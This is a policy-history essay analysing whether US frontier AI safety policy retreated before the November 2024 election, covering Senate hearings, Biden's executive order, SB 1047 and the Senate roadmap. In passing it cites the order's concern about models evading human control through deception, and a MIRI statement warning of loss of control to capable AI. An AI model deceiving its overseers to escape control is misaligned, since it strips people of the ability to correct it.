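# Did the US retreat from frontier AI safety policy begin before the 2024 election?

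## US frontier AI safety policy in 2023 and what counts as a retreat

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, usually those trained with the most computing power. In the summer of 2023, these included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Frontier AI safety policy covers government measures to prevent severe harm from such models: rules on testing, reporting, licensing and liability, and public bodies with the skill to apply them.

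The United States had almost no frontier AI safety policy when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, a little was in force and much more had been proposed or promised. A senior Republican senator proposed having a federal agency license advanced AI, the head of OpenAI agreed with him under oath, fifteen companies made safety promises to the White House, and President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report to the government. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and federal officials afterwards spoke mostly about winning the AI race.

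The general election on 5 November 2024 separates the two periods and is the obvious explanation for the change between them, but some events that people cite as signs of retreat came earlier. In May 2024, four senators published a long-awaited AI report that left most of the drafting of laws to committees, and that September, California's governor vetoed the state's main frontier safety bill. Whether these events were part of the same retreat as the revocation depends on what one thinks retreated.

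### The feared harms and the tools against them

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) states the feared harms most exactly in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), learns from broad data, works in many settings, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order lists three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had fitted safeguards against these uses. The general part of the definition survives in *The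 FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 House bill text from Representative Trahan's office (2026), which describes a foundation model by its broad training data, generality and adaptability.

Governments have four main tools for making frontier AI safer, and they differ in how much power they give the state. Testing means searching a model for dangerous abilities, often through "red-teaming", in which specialists attack the system to find its flaws. Reporting rules require developers to give officials the test results or other facts about the model. Licensing goes much further, because developers need permission before training or releasing certain models, and officials can refuse. Liability lets people harmed by a model sue the company, and the prospect of lawsuits is supposed to make the company careful beforehand.

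Measuring danger directly was difficult in 2023; the White House and the companies described safety evaluation as an open area of scientific inquiry. Biden's order therefore covered models above a compute threshold, measured in the arithmetical operations used to train them. The provisional threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and the Secretary of Commerce could change both. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that the European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, and attached registration and safety duties to it.

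### The peak of 2023

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI, led by its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows Hawley asking whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican on the full committee, noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and said he wanted an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for AI tools. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency but accepted that some tools might need a license. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham and three Democrats, Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, as supporters of a federal AI agency.

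Senators raised many concerns besides catastrophe. Blumenthal said that his biggest nightmare was mass unemployment. Marsha Blackburn pressed Altman on payment for musicians, and Amy Klobuchar pressed him on election misinformation and the survival of local newspapers. Durbin, though supportive, observed that the Senate's founders had designed it to slow things down. The hearing is good evidence that senators of both parties wanted to regulate AI, but weaker evidence that they had a settled view about frontier models.

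The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), dated 21 July, sets out commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed, among other things, to let insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the parameters that make up a model) from theft, and to publish what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

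Where one of the companies' voluntary commitments referred to particular models, the fuller text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited it to models more powerful than any then on the market, so those promises covered no released model on the day the companies signed. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force, and the White House presented them as a first step toward binding obligations. The commitments created no legal duty of their own, but *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023) notes that a company that broke a public promise might face action from the Federal Trade Commission for deceiving consumers.

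The most demanding proposal for legislation came that September. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates this one-page proposal, the Hawley-Blumenthal framework, to 8 September. In the version from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license. Licensees would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. Injured people could sue, and Congress would clarify that Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. The framework was not limited to frontier models, since it also covered facial recognition and other high-risk uses.

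*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023) quotes Blumenthal calling the one-page framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". The framework was not binding, but he hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, was pursuing a separate process and convened the first of nine expert forums on 13 September (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*).

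Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It told the Secretary of Commerce to impose reporting requirements within 90 days, by late January 2024. Developers of models above the threshold would have to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the standards agency NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies were to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software exploits, attempts to influence events, and self-replication.

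The order's reporting provisions required developers to share information but did not let officials halt a training run or forbid a release. The order therefore demanded much less of developers than the Hawley-Blumenthal framework would have, but unlike the framework, it was in force. In a summer 2024 analysis, Brookings called the reporting rules one of the only legally binding transparency mechanisms for the developers of the most powerful systems. It also noted that a new president could undo the work quickly, because Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the White House had acted on executive authority alone.

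The last large event of 2023 was Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in early November, where Vice President Kamala Harris led the American delegation and China took part. The governments there issued the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement without legal force. In a speech before the summit, Harris argued against a narrow focus on existential risk, saying that harms to individual rights "also feel existential" to the people who suffer them. Even at the peak of its safety policy, the administration treated AI safety as broader than preventing catastrophe.

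### Five things that could fall

"Retreat" is too loose a word for events this various. It helps to ask about five things separately, each with its own starting level.

Political attention is the time and effort that politicians give to severe harm from frontier models. The handiest measure is the number of AI bills, but it is crude because most of those bills have nothing to do with frontier models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a rise from 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 to 181 in 2023. In the paper's own survey of about 500 local elected officials in each of those years, the share who thought that government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in the early summer of 2023. Among Republicans, it rose from 43% to 68%. These town and county politicians have no vote in Congress, but a later partisan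 split would have to start from these levels of support.

A bill or framework is more ambitious the more it would require of developers if it became law. The baseline is licensing by an independent body, the high point reached in September 2023. A later proposal that would require only reports or study is less ambitious, even if its sponsors talk about danger just as much.

Binding duties are legal obligations in force. The federal baseline for them is low and starts late, because frontier developers had no general duty to report to the government about their models before the executive order, and the order scheduled reporting to begin in early 2024. The order's text does not show how strictly the Department of Commerce later enforced the duty.

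Government capacity means the staff, money and technical skill to test models and understand the results. Biden's order gave NIST until late July 2024 to produce testing guidelines and told the Department of Energy to plan its own testing tools, as far as appropriations allowed. The AI Safety Institute, the government's new model-testing body inside NIST, was still building up during 2024. Government capacity was only beginning to develop in autumn 2023, so that period cannot serve as its peak.

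Company support means the position AI developers take on binding rules, both in public and in lobbying. The voluntary commitments are imperfect evidence of that position, because a company may make promises hoping to avoid laws. Altman's testimony is better evidence, and Montgomery's shows that the industry disagreed from the start about whether to create a new agency.

These five can move at different times, as the situation on 15 May 2024 shows. That day Schumer and three colleagues published their report, known as the roadmap. *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away*, in National Journal, noted that the four had left most of the work on a bill to the committees. The roadmap looks less ambitious than the licensing page of the previous September. But the reporting duty in Biden's order was still in force that day, and the AI Safety Institute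 was growing. Not every senator had become less ambitious, either. A month earlier, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had proposed a framework for oversight of frontier models, aimed at catastrophic misuse (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Reed's office).

The five also differ in how closely their timing is tied to the presidency. A duty that rests on one president's signature normally lasts until another president removes it. Trump revoked the old order on inauguration day, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*), and days later ordered a review of every action agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). It is therefore unsurprising, on almost any theory, that binding federal duties fell after the vote. Attention, ambition and company support did not depend on a president's signature and could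 have fallen in any month.

### The dates

| Date | Event | Measure concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Senate hearing at which Graham proposes licensing | Attention, company support |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments | Company support |
| 8 September 2023 | Hawley and Blumenthal publish their licensing framework | Ambition |
| 13 September 2023 | Schumer convenes the first Senate AI forum | Attention |
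| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the 2023 executive order | Binding duties, capacity |
| Early November 2023 | Bletchley summit in Britain | Attention |
| February 2024 | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | Ambition |
| April 2024 | Romney, Reed, Moran and King propose oversight of frontier models | Ambition |
| 15 May 2024 | Schumer's group publishes the Senate roadmap | Ambition |
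| July 2024 | Republican platform promises to repeal the executive order | Binding duties |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Binding duties |
| **5 November 2024** | **THE VOTE: Trump wins the presidential election** | |
| **20 January 2025** | **THE INAUGURATION: Trump takes office and revokes the executive order** | Binding duties |
| Late January 2025 | Trump orders a review of all actions under the revoked order | Binding duties, capacity |
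| May 2025 | House passes a ten-year bar on enforcing state AI laws | Binding duties |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department renames the AI Safety Institute | Capacity |

The question is which of the five had fallen before 5 November 2024, each measured from its own earlier high point. Ambition peaked in September 2023 and capacity some time in 2024. Newsom's veto stopped California from creating new duties for frontier developers but removed no existing ones, so it counts as a duty forgone. Whether it also marks a fall in ambition depends on what the bill's supporters and opponents asked for next.

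## The competing explanations and the dates each one predicts

Most writers who explain the retreat name several causes and few try to date it, but their arguments imply dates. If Trump's election caused the change, proposals should have remained ambitious until November 2024. If politicians lost interest in a new subject, the decline should have begun within months of the 2023 peak, regardless of who led the polls.

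### Six causes, and a doubt about the effect

Most people's first explanation is the election. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) argues that Western governments are turning away from AI safety mainly because of the Trump administration's influence, but also because of geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success. His American evidence mostly compares years. Both chambers of Congress explored AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal ones in their place. Such a coarse comparison fits a turn in the spring of 2024 nearly as well as one in January 2025.

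Kraus uses dates to test an explanation in one case. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, although France itself had proposed covering such models eighteen months earlier. Trump's victory came a year later and cannot have caused that reversal, so Kraus instead explains it by the French government's desire to protect the French start-up Mistral. The French case shows that a government could reverse its position without Trump, but not that the American government did so.

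If Trump's backers in the technology industry drove the change, Republican positions could have shifted before the election, starting in the summer of 2024, once those backers had committed themselves. *Electoral Polls and Economic Uncertainty* (2026) dates Elon Musk's endorsement of Trump to 13 July. Democrats and federal agencies would still have had no reason to move before the vote.

A second explanation emphasizes lobbying by the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, argues that companies spent 2023 calling themselves pro-regulation and then helped to recast regulation as a barrier to innovation. Its main example is Sam Altman, who called regulation "essential" before the Senate in May 2023 and whose company, OpenAI, was lobbying against SB 1047 in August 2024. The institute links the companies' reversal to a shift of power toward deregulation,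 but OpenAI's lobbying came before the election, so a Trump victory isn't needed to explain it.

If lobbying explains the retreat, company support for regulation should hold while regulation is only being discussed, and fall when a bill that would cost companies money has enforceable text and could be signed into law. Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's essay written between the 2024 election and the inauguration, makes much the same point: seeing fears about extinction turned into legislation in California probably made companies "sit up and rethink". The essay rejects the theory that safety talk was a ploy to burden smaller rivals, because large firms would then have welcomed SB 1047, but they opposed it or worked to weaken it.

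The companies' public language may have changed before their lobbying did. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded fourteen texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for signs of excessive trust in technology. He found that the executives grew more polarised after ChatGPT's launch and that techno-optimism rose overall. That would put the start of the shift towards optimism near the start of the safety surge, but fourteen texts over eight years are too few to date the shift to the month.

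Air Street Press also offers the fullest version of a third explanation, that the predicted harms did not arrive. It argues that by the end of 2024, AI-assisted biological attack remained more hypothetical than real, autonomous agents were too brittle for sophisticated misuse, and fake media had not wrecked an election. On this account, concern faded as months passed without these harms, which implies a slow decline through 2024 with no particular break in November, and a recovery when the evidence changed. The evidence did begin to change. Kraus notes that by August 2025 Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards over concerns about biological threats. A related explanation is that AI was visibly useful. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose from 2022 to 2024, but the American rise was only 4 percent, against 10 in France and Germany, which seems too small to explain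 a shift in Congress.

The fourth explanation is that safety advocates overreached, and its best-known statement appeared four weeks after the vote. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the policy window ChatGPT opened "was too small for the ambitions thrown at it". Advocates tried to regulate systems that did not exist yet. To justify this, they had to describe vivid dangers, and their caveats got lost in hurried meetings and press coverage. Some officials came to believe that AI-designed pathogens were far more imminent than the evidence supported, and when later studies found limited current risk, the advocates lost credibility. The rules they wanted would also have required paperwork and reporting immediately, while the benefits were years away. SB 1047 failed and left an organised opposition, much of which had kept fighting after the bill's supporters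 made substantial concessions.

Leicht thinks there is strong evidence that the dangers are real, and he concedes that his argument is weaker if AI could become dangerous in a sudden jump, with no smaller accidents to prepare the public. He objects to the timing, and would have used the first window to build and protect public institutions such as the AI Safety Institute, which met much less resistance than binding rules did. The distinctive prediction of his explanation is that ambition and company support should fall after each contested push for binding rules, while government capacity should hold up wherever it is separate from those rules. By his own account, the American institute was not separate, because it came out of the contested 2023 executive order.

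When Leicht wrote on 3 December 2024, the order was still in force, so he could only describe it as in peril. Of the two American setbacks he lists, one had happened before the vote and the other was a forecast based on the result.

Leicht's later essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, written after Vice President Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025, instead attributes the victories of 2023 to first impressions. It argues that politicians knew they did not understand AI and turned to experts, who gave them cautious conclusions along with the facts. Once politicians had learned something about AI, or thought they had, those experts lost their advantage. Polls showed that voters favoured safety rules but did not consider the subject a priority, and neither party made it part of its platform. AI Now, which shares few of Leicht's sympathies, also calls the consensus of 2023 superficial.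 This explanation predicts that, even without opposition, attention would decline in both parties from around the turn of 2024, and that policy would then become less ambitious.

The sixth explanation is competition with China. Kraus reports that American searches for "AI race" rose markedly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The idea of a race was therefore spreading in the same months as the safety surge, so this explanation works only if the competition intensified later. Kraus offers two events that could mark that change. In autumn 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire superhuman AI, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Nvidia's shares suffered a record loss. AI Now adds a speech that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave on 24 October 2024, twelve days before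 the election. In it, Sullivan cast the government as an enabler of the leading AI companies in a contest with China.

Competition with China does not by itself require weaker safety rules. Biden expanded controls on chip exports to China while his reporting rules for developers were in force. If competition with China was the main cause of the retreat, the new policies should be about chips, electricity and investment. Explaining the repeal of testing requirements would take a further argument.

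The last explanation is that the United States had little to retreat from. AI Now says most government safety efforts were voluntary and led by industry, and finds "vanishingly little progress legislatively" at the federal level, though it counts Biden's executive order as a bright spot. If so, federal duties could not fall until Trump revoked the order. This is a strong argument about binding duties but a weak one about ambition, since a senator can abandon a licensing proposal that never became law. Air Street Press suggests a more optimistic version, in which the debate cooled because the safety camp had got much of what it wanted, including government tests of new models before release. Attention to safety would then have fallen as the government's capacity rose.

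### What the order of events can rule out

Dates can help us judge these explanations only because a cause cannot come after its effect, and that rule excludes less than it seems to. If the ambition of Senate proposals fell in May 2024, the claim that only the election mattered would be hard to defend, unless senators were acting on the result they expected. The election could still have made the decline worse, because a decline can begin for one reason and steepen for another. Testing whether it did requires comparing the pace of decline before and after the vote, which is much harder than finding when the decline began.

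Political scientists use process tracing to explain single events by looking within one case for evidence that would distinguish between rival causes. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence into four tests, building on categories from Stephen Van Evera's 1997 guide to methods and on later work by Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

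Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing only leaves it possible. A robbery suspect who was out of town that day is ruled out, but being in town doesn't prove guilt, since thousands of other people were there too. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, as when a suspect is found with the stolen goods, but failing doesn't eliminate it, because the suspect may have hidden them well. Collier's table also has a "doubly decisive" test, which confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the rest, and a "straw-in-the-wind" test, which only slightly changes confidence in a hypothesis.

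Dates mostly supply hoop tests, which an explanation must pass but which do little to confirm it. If the companies' lobbying weakened a bill, the lobbying must have come first, but showing that it did proves little because companies lobby all the time. Smoking guns tend to come from what people wrote or admitted. For example, a message in which a Senate aide explains why a licensing clause was removed would be stronger evidence than a year of dates in the right order. Blatter's *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously* lists "confessions" beside smoking guns as the typical evidence of this kind of research.

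Mahoney, following Van Evera, points out that when the facts are doubtful, even hoop and smoking-gun tests weaken into straws in the wind. The facts about AI policy are often doubtful. The Senate roadmap was published on 15 May 2024, but the senators must have settled its contents earlier, on unannounced dates. A cause has to precede those decisions, so an event shortly before publication may have come too late to be one.

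A single date can also fit several explanations. In August and September 2024, the companies were lobbying hard against SB 1047, the opposition that Leicht describes was organising, and Trump had a good chance of winning the election. An event in those months is consistent with all three explanations. January 2025 has the same problem, because Trump took office in the same month as DeepSeek's release.

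When causes coincide, looking at what changed as well as when can help separate them. Wang (2026) argues that different causes of the same general kind of event usually affect its details differently. If companies weakened a bill, it should have lost the clauses they disliked. If a bill suffered because predicted harms had not appeared, it should have lost its most speculative provisions, and its critics should have complained about the lack of evidence. Location also helps separate causes. Trump's victory gave California's Democratic governor no obvious partisan reason to oppose a safety bill, but the bill's cost to local companies did give him a reason to oppose it.

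More than one of these explanations may be right. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, observes that mutually exclusive explanations are "exceedingly rare" in social science, although the standard methods assume them. The explanations here overlap a good deal. Advocates' warnings looked like overreach because the harms they warned of had not appeared, and talk of China gave lobbyists a better argument. Evidence for one explanation is therefore often not evidence against another that overlaps with it.

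### Acting on an election before it happens

The election explanation can account for a retreat that began before the vote mainly by arguing that people anticipated the result. Air Street Press explicitly claims that technology companies rushed to present themselves as champions of American values as Trump's return "became likelier". It cites companies opening their models to military use but gives no dates, so readers can't check whether the rush tracked Trump's chances. The claim needs to be more exact before it can be tested.

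Economists have one ready. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, studied American states that capped punitive damages, a reform that lowers the legal risk of practising medicine. The supply of doctors in those states began to rise before the caps took effect. In their model, the outcome today depends on the policy in force today and on the policies people expect in each later period:

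y(t) = λ0·d(t) + λ1·E[d(t+1)] + λ2·E[d(t+2)] + … + error

Here y is the outcome, d is 1 when the policy is in force and 0 otherwise, E[ ] is what people expect at time t, and each λ is the strength of a response.

In the American case, let d stand for Trump being in office. Before the inauguration d is 0, so the first term vanishes. For every period after January 2025, the expected value of d is just the perceived chance that he wins, p(t). If the response does not depend on how far away the inauguration is, the remaining terms collapse into one:

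fall before the inauguration = a × p(t)

The constant *a* is the full response people would make if they were certain Trump would take office. The response should rise and fall with p(t), then jump on election night, when p reaches 1, by a × (1 − p), where p is the value just before the result. Binding duties depend on d itself, so they should drop only at the inauguration, whatever people expected.

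Prediction markets give a rough estimate of p(t). Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, tracked Trump's price on Polymarket, the largest of these markets. It rose after the assassination attempt in July, fell when Kamala Harris became the Democratic nominee and again after her September debate with Trump, and reached 95% before midnight on election day. A week before the vote it was 66.7%, according to *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026). Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, report that the markets put Trump's chances 5 to 10 points higher than the leading poll-based models did that autumn, and that Nate Silver's model finished at 50–50.

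Actors who believed the Polymarket price would still have had a third of their full response to make on election night, and those who believed Silver's forecast would have had half. Pure anticipation therefore cannot explain a retreat that was complete before the vote. It also predicts a pause in August and September 2024, when the market price fell, which few of the other explanations predict. That prediction is uncertain because *Electoral Polls and Economic Uncertainty* finds no reversal of Trump's polling trend after Biden withdrew, so an aide who watched polls rather than markets may have seen no reason to pause.

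Trump already had some chance of winning in 2023. Anyone who took that chance seriously had made part of their response by the peak, so only a later rise in p can explain a fall from it. If p were, hypothetically, 40% in September 2023 and 50% in May 2024, the fall between those dates would be 0.1 × a, compared with 0.33 × a to 0.5 × a on election night. If the early fall were larger than the one at the election, it would have some other cause, or actors would be responding to more than the odds.

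Senate aides and company executives may well respond to more than Trump's odds of winning, and nobody recorded what they thought those odds were. Some would wait until the odds reached a threshold and then act all at once. Others would act in the opposite direction. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered species on their land before a law to protect the species could restrict building. An official who expected Trump to repeal a rule had a reason to finish it quickly, so anticipation could have increased safety activity in late 2024 as well as reduced it.

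When Malani and Reif ignored anticipation, they estimated that the caps raised the supply of doctors by 1.1% after adoption. When they treated the early movement as anticipation, the estimate rose to between 1.5% and 2.6%, with a further 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before adoption. Counting every change before 5 November 2024 as evidence against the election explanation would likewise risk ignoring anticipation and understating the election's effect.

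But the early movement could also have helped bring about the reform, or a third factor could have caused both. Malani and Reif say the pattern in the data cannot settle which explanation is right. Few people would argue that a cooling debate on AI safety got Trump elected, but a common cause is more plausible. Leicht mentions a general mood against bureaucracy, which could have weakened support for AI rules and helped Trump at the same time. Malani and Reif also had evidence that doctors had a reason to move early and that newspapers had discussed the reforms for years. The equivalent here would be evidence that a particular senator or company expected Trump to win and stood to gain by acting first.

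### An update with invented numbers

Bayes's theorem can show how much such evidence should count. It uses a prior (how likely the hypothesis seemed beforehand), the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and the chance of finding it if the hypothesis is false. In an appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing*, Bennett applies the theorem to the question of why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. He starts with an illustrative prior of 40% for the theory that a moral taboo prevented their use. Passing a hoop test raises that probability only to 46%, while failing it lowers the probability to 18%. Finding a smoking gun raises it to 73%, and failing to find one lowers it to 36%.

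The same sum works for the retreat. **Every number in this example is invented.** Let the hypothesis be that senators lowered their ambitions in spring 2024 mainly because they expected Trump to win, and give it a prior of 30%. Now imagine that a historian finds an email from April 2024 in which an aide advises dropping a licensing clause because a Trump administration would never enforce it. People rarely write such things down, so say that the chance of finding the email is 15% if the hypothesis is true. If it is false, some aide might still have offered that excuse; call the chance 3%. Then:

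updated probability = (0.30 × 0.15) / (0.30 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.03) = 0.045 / 0.066 ≈ 0.68

The email raises the hypothesis's probability from 30% to 68%. The increase comes from the ratio of 15 to 3, so evidence that is unlikely under the hypothesis can still be strong if it is much less likely under the alternatives.

If the historian instead searches the archive and finds nothing, the probability of the hypothesis falls only slightly. The chance of finding nothing was 85% if the hypothesis is true and 97% if it is false, so the probability goes from 30% to (0.30 × 0.85) / (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.97), or about 27%. If nobody has searched the archive, the probability should stay at 30%.

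A date alone is usually weaker evidence than the email. Lobbying, overreach, missing harms and a fading surge are all consistent with a decline before November 2024, so observing one does little to distinguish between them, and the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Bennett warns that in social science the inputs are often subjective guesses, and that people who start with different guesses may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. The calculation also groups all rival explanations together as "false", which is misleading when two explanations are true at once.

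### The predicted dates

The election explanation has two rows in the table because it predicts an earlier date if the retreat began in anticipation of the election. The dates in the table are inferences from each argument, and in most cases its proponents did not state them.

| Explanation | Argued by | When the fall should begin | What should happen at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The election and its technology-industry backers, without anticipation | Kraus, as the chief of several causes | 5 November 2024; from July 2024 among Republicans close to the backers; 20 January 2025 for binding duties | A sharp break in attention, ambition and company support |
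| The election, with anticipation | Air Street Press | Whenever Trump's perceived chances rise, with a pause when they fall | A jump equal to the part of the response still to come |
| Industry lobbying | AI Now Institute; Kraus | When a costly bill comes near to passing; in California, during 2024 | No break unless the vote changes which bills can pass |
| Predicted harms that did not arrive | Air Street Press; Leicht | Gradually, through 2024 | No break; a recovery after serious harm or new evidence of danger |
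| Overreach by safety advocates | Leicht | After each contested push for binding rules, above all SB 1047 in 2024 | No break; an organised opposition persists |
| A shallow surge in 2023 | Leicht; AI Now Institute | Around the turn of 2024, attention first, in both parties | No break |
| Competition with China | Kraus; AI Now Institute | In steps, in autumn 2024 and January 2025 | No break at the vote itself |
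| Little to retreat from | AI Now Institute | No fall in binding federal duties before 20 January 2025 | No change in binding duties until the inauguration |

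## The Senate, from Schumer's 2023 framework to the May 2024 roadmap

The Senate roadmap of 15 May 2024 is the obvious place to look for an early retreat in Congress. It appeared almost six months before the election, after Chuck Schumer had been promising AI legislation for more than a year. Schumer led the group that wrote it, which also included Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Within a day, critics complained that the four senators had proposed almost no laws. Whether they had also retreated depends on Schumer's original aims, which were more modest than the mood of 2023 might suggest.

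### Schumer's proposals in 2023

Schumer's first proposal on testing was his firmest. On 13 April 2023 he announced a framework that would require companies to let independent experts test AI systems before each public release or update, and to show users the results, according to Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*. He also promised a comprehensive legislative proposal, but Insurance Journal (2023) noted that he had not yet drafted one.

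On 21 June Schumer presented a fuller version at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He told the audience that "innovation must be our north star" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*). He wanted guardrails partly because people who thought AI unsafe might stifle innovation or stop it altogether. SAFE stood for security, accountability, foundations (democratic ones) and explainability. The dangers he listed included job losses, misinformation, new weapons and "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether".

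He did not repeat the testing requirement from April. He warned of a free-for-all if there were no rules on how companies develop, audit and deploy AI, but he named only one specific duty that Congress needed to impose, which was for companies to make their systems explain their answers to users in simple terms. He also did not mention licensing, which Lindsey Graham and Sam Altman had both endorsed before a Senate subcommittee five weeks earlier.

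Schumer may have left the testing requirement out of a speech without giving it up. If he did give it up, he probably did so between April and June 2023. Political attention to AI was still rising then and SB 1047 did not exist, so neither Trump's prospects nor the fight over that California bill is a likely reason. Schumer said he had spent months talking to more than a hundred developers, executives, researchers and advocates. Their advice may have changed his mind, but he did not say so.

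Schumer was bolder about the legislative process. He argued that ordinary hearings would be too slow, so he would bring experts and senators together in "AI Insight Forums" and work toward comprehensive legislation. When asked for a timeline, he said it would take months rather than years, according to the CSIS (2023) transcript. He cautioned that success was not guaranteed and said the committees must remain the "key drivers" of Congress's response.

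Companies had little to fear from Schumer's framework. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Google and Meta both welcomed it, but noted that the details of any legislation remained sparse. That September, Raul and Syeda (2023), two lawyers at Sidley Austin, described the framework in *Schumer Framework May Forge US Model On AI Governance* as committed "as a first principle" to preserving innovation and intellectual property rights. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published their licensing framework the same week, so the Senate had two quite different approaches to AI at the height of its interest.

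### Nine forums and a divided panel

The nine forums ran from 13 September to 6 December 2023. More than 150 experts took part, and Schumer later said over 70 senators had attended at least one. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates attended the first forum, along with union presidents and civil rights leaders.

The eighth forum, on 6 December, covered catastrophic risk. Its title that day was "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). In the statement, Bourgon argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. The roadmap lists the same forum under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The change hints at softer language, though the roadmap's appendix still describes the forum's purpose as preventing doomsday scenarios.

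The seventeen guests included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to have warned about advanced AI, and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. There were also skeptics, such as Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. According to the senators' summary, some guests were very optimistic and others feared severe harm, and they agreed mainly that the subject needed more research. The Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that Schumer told reporters the panelists were calmer than public warnings about AI.

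Eleven months before the election, senators who attended had therefore heard eminent people disagree about how serious the danger was. That disagreement is a plausible reason to recommend study instead of legal duties.

### What the roadmap contains

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap covers eight areas: innovation; the workforce; high-impact uses such as health care and lending; elections; privacy and liability; transparency and copyright; safeguarding against AI risks; and national security.

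The roadmap is most specific about money. The senators wanted federal spending on AI outside defense to reach at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure they took from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Participants in the innovation forum had discussed a gradual increase, from $8 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. The senators asked for emergency appropriations to close the gap between existing spending and the $32 billion target. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, Schumer called this a surge "to secure America's dominance in AI". A year earlier, he had publicly asked whether federal intervention to encourage innovation was necessary at all.

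Some of the money the roadmap called for was to expand the government's capacity for AI safety work. Its priorities included the AI Safety Institute and testing infrastructure at NIST. Under defense, the senators supported model evaluation facilities at the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could make worse.

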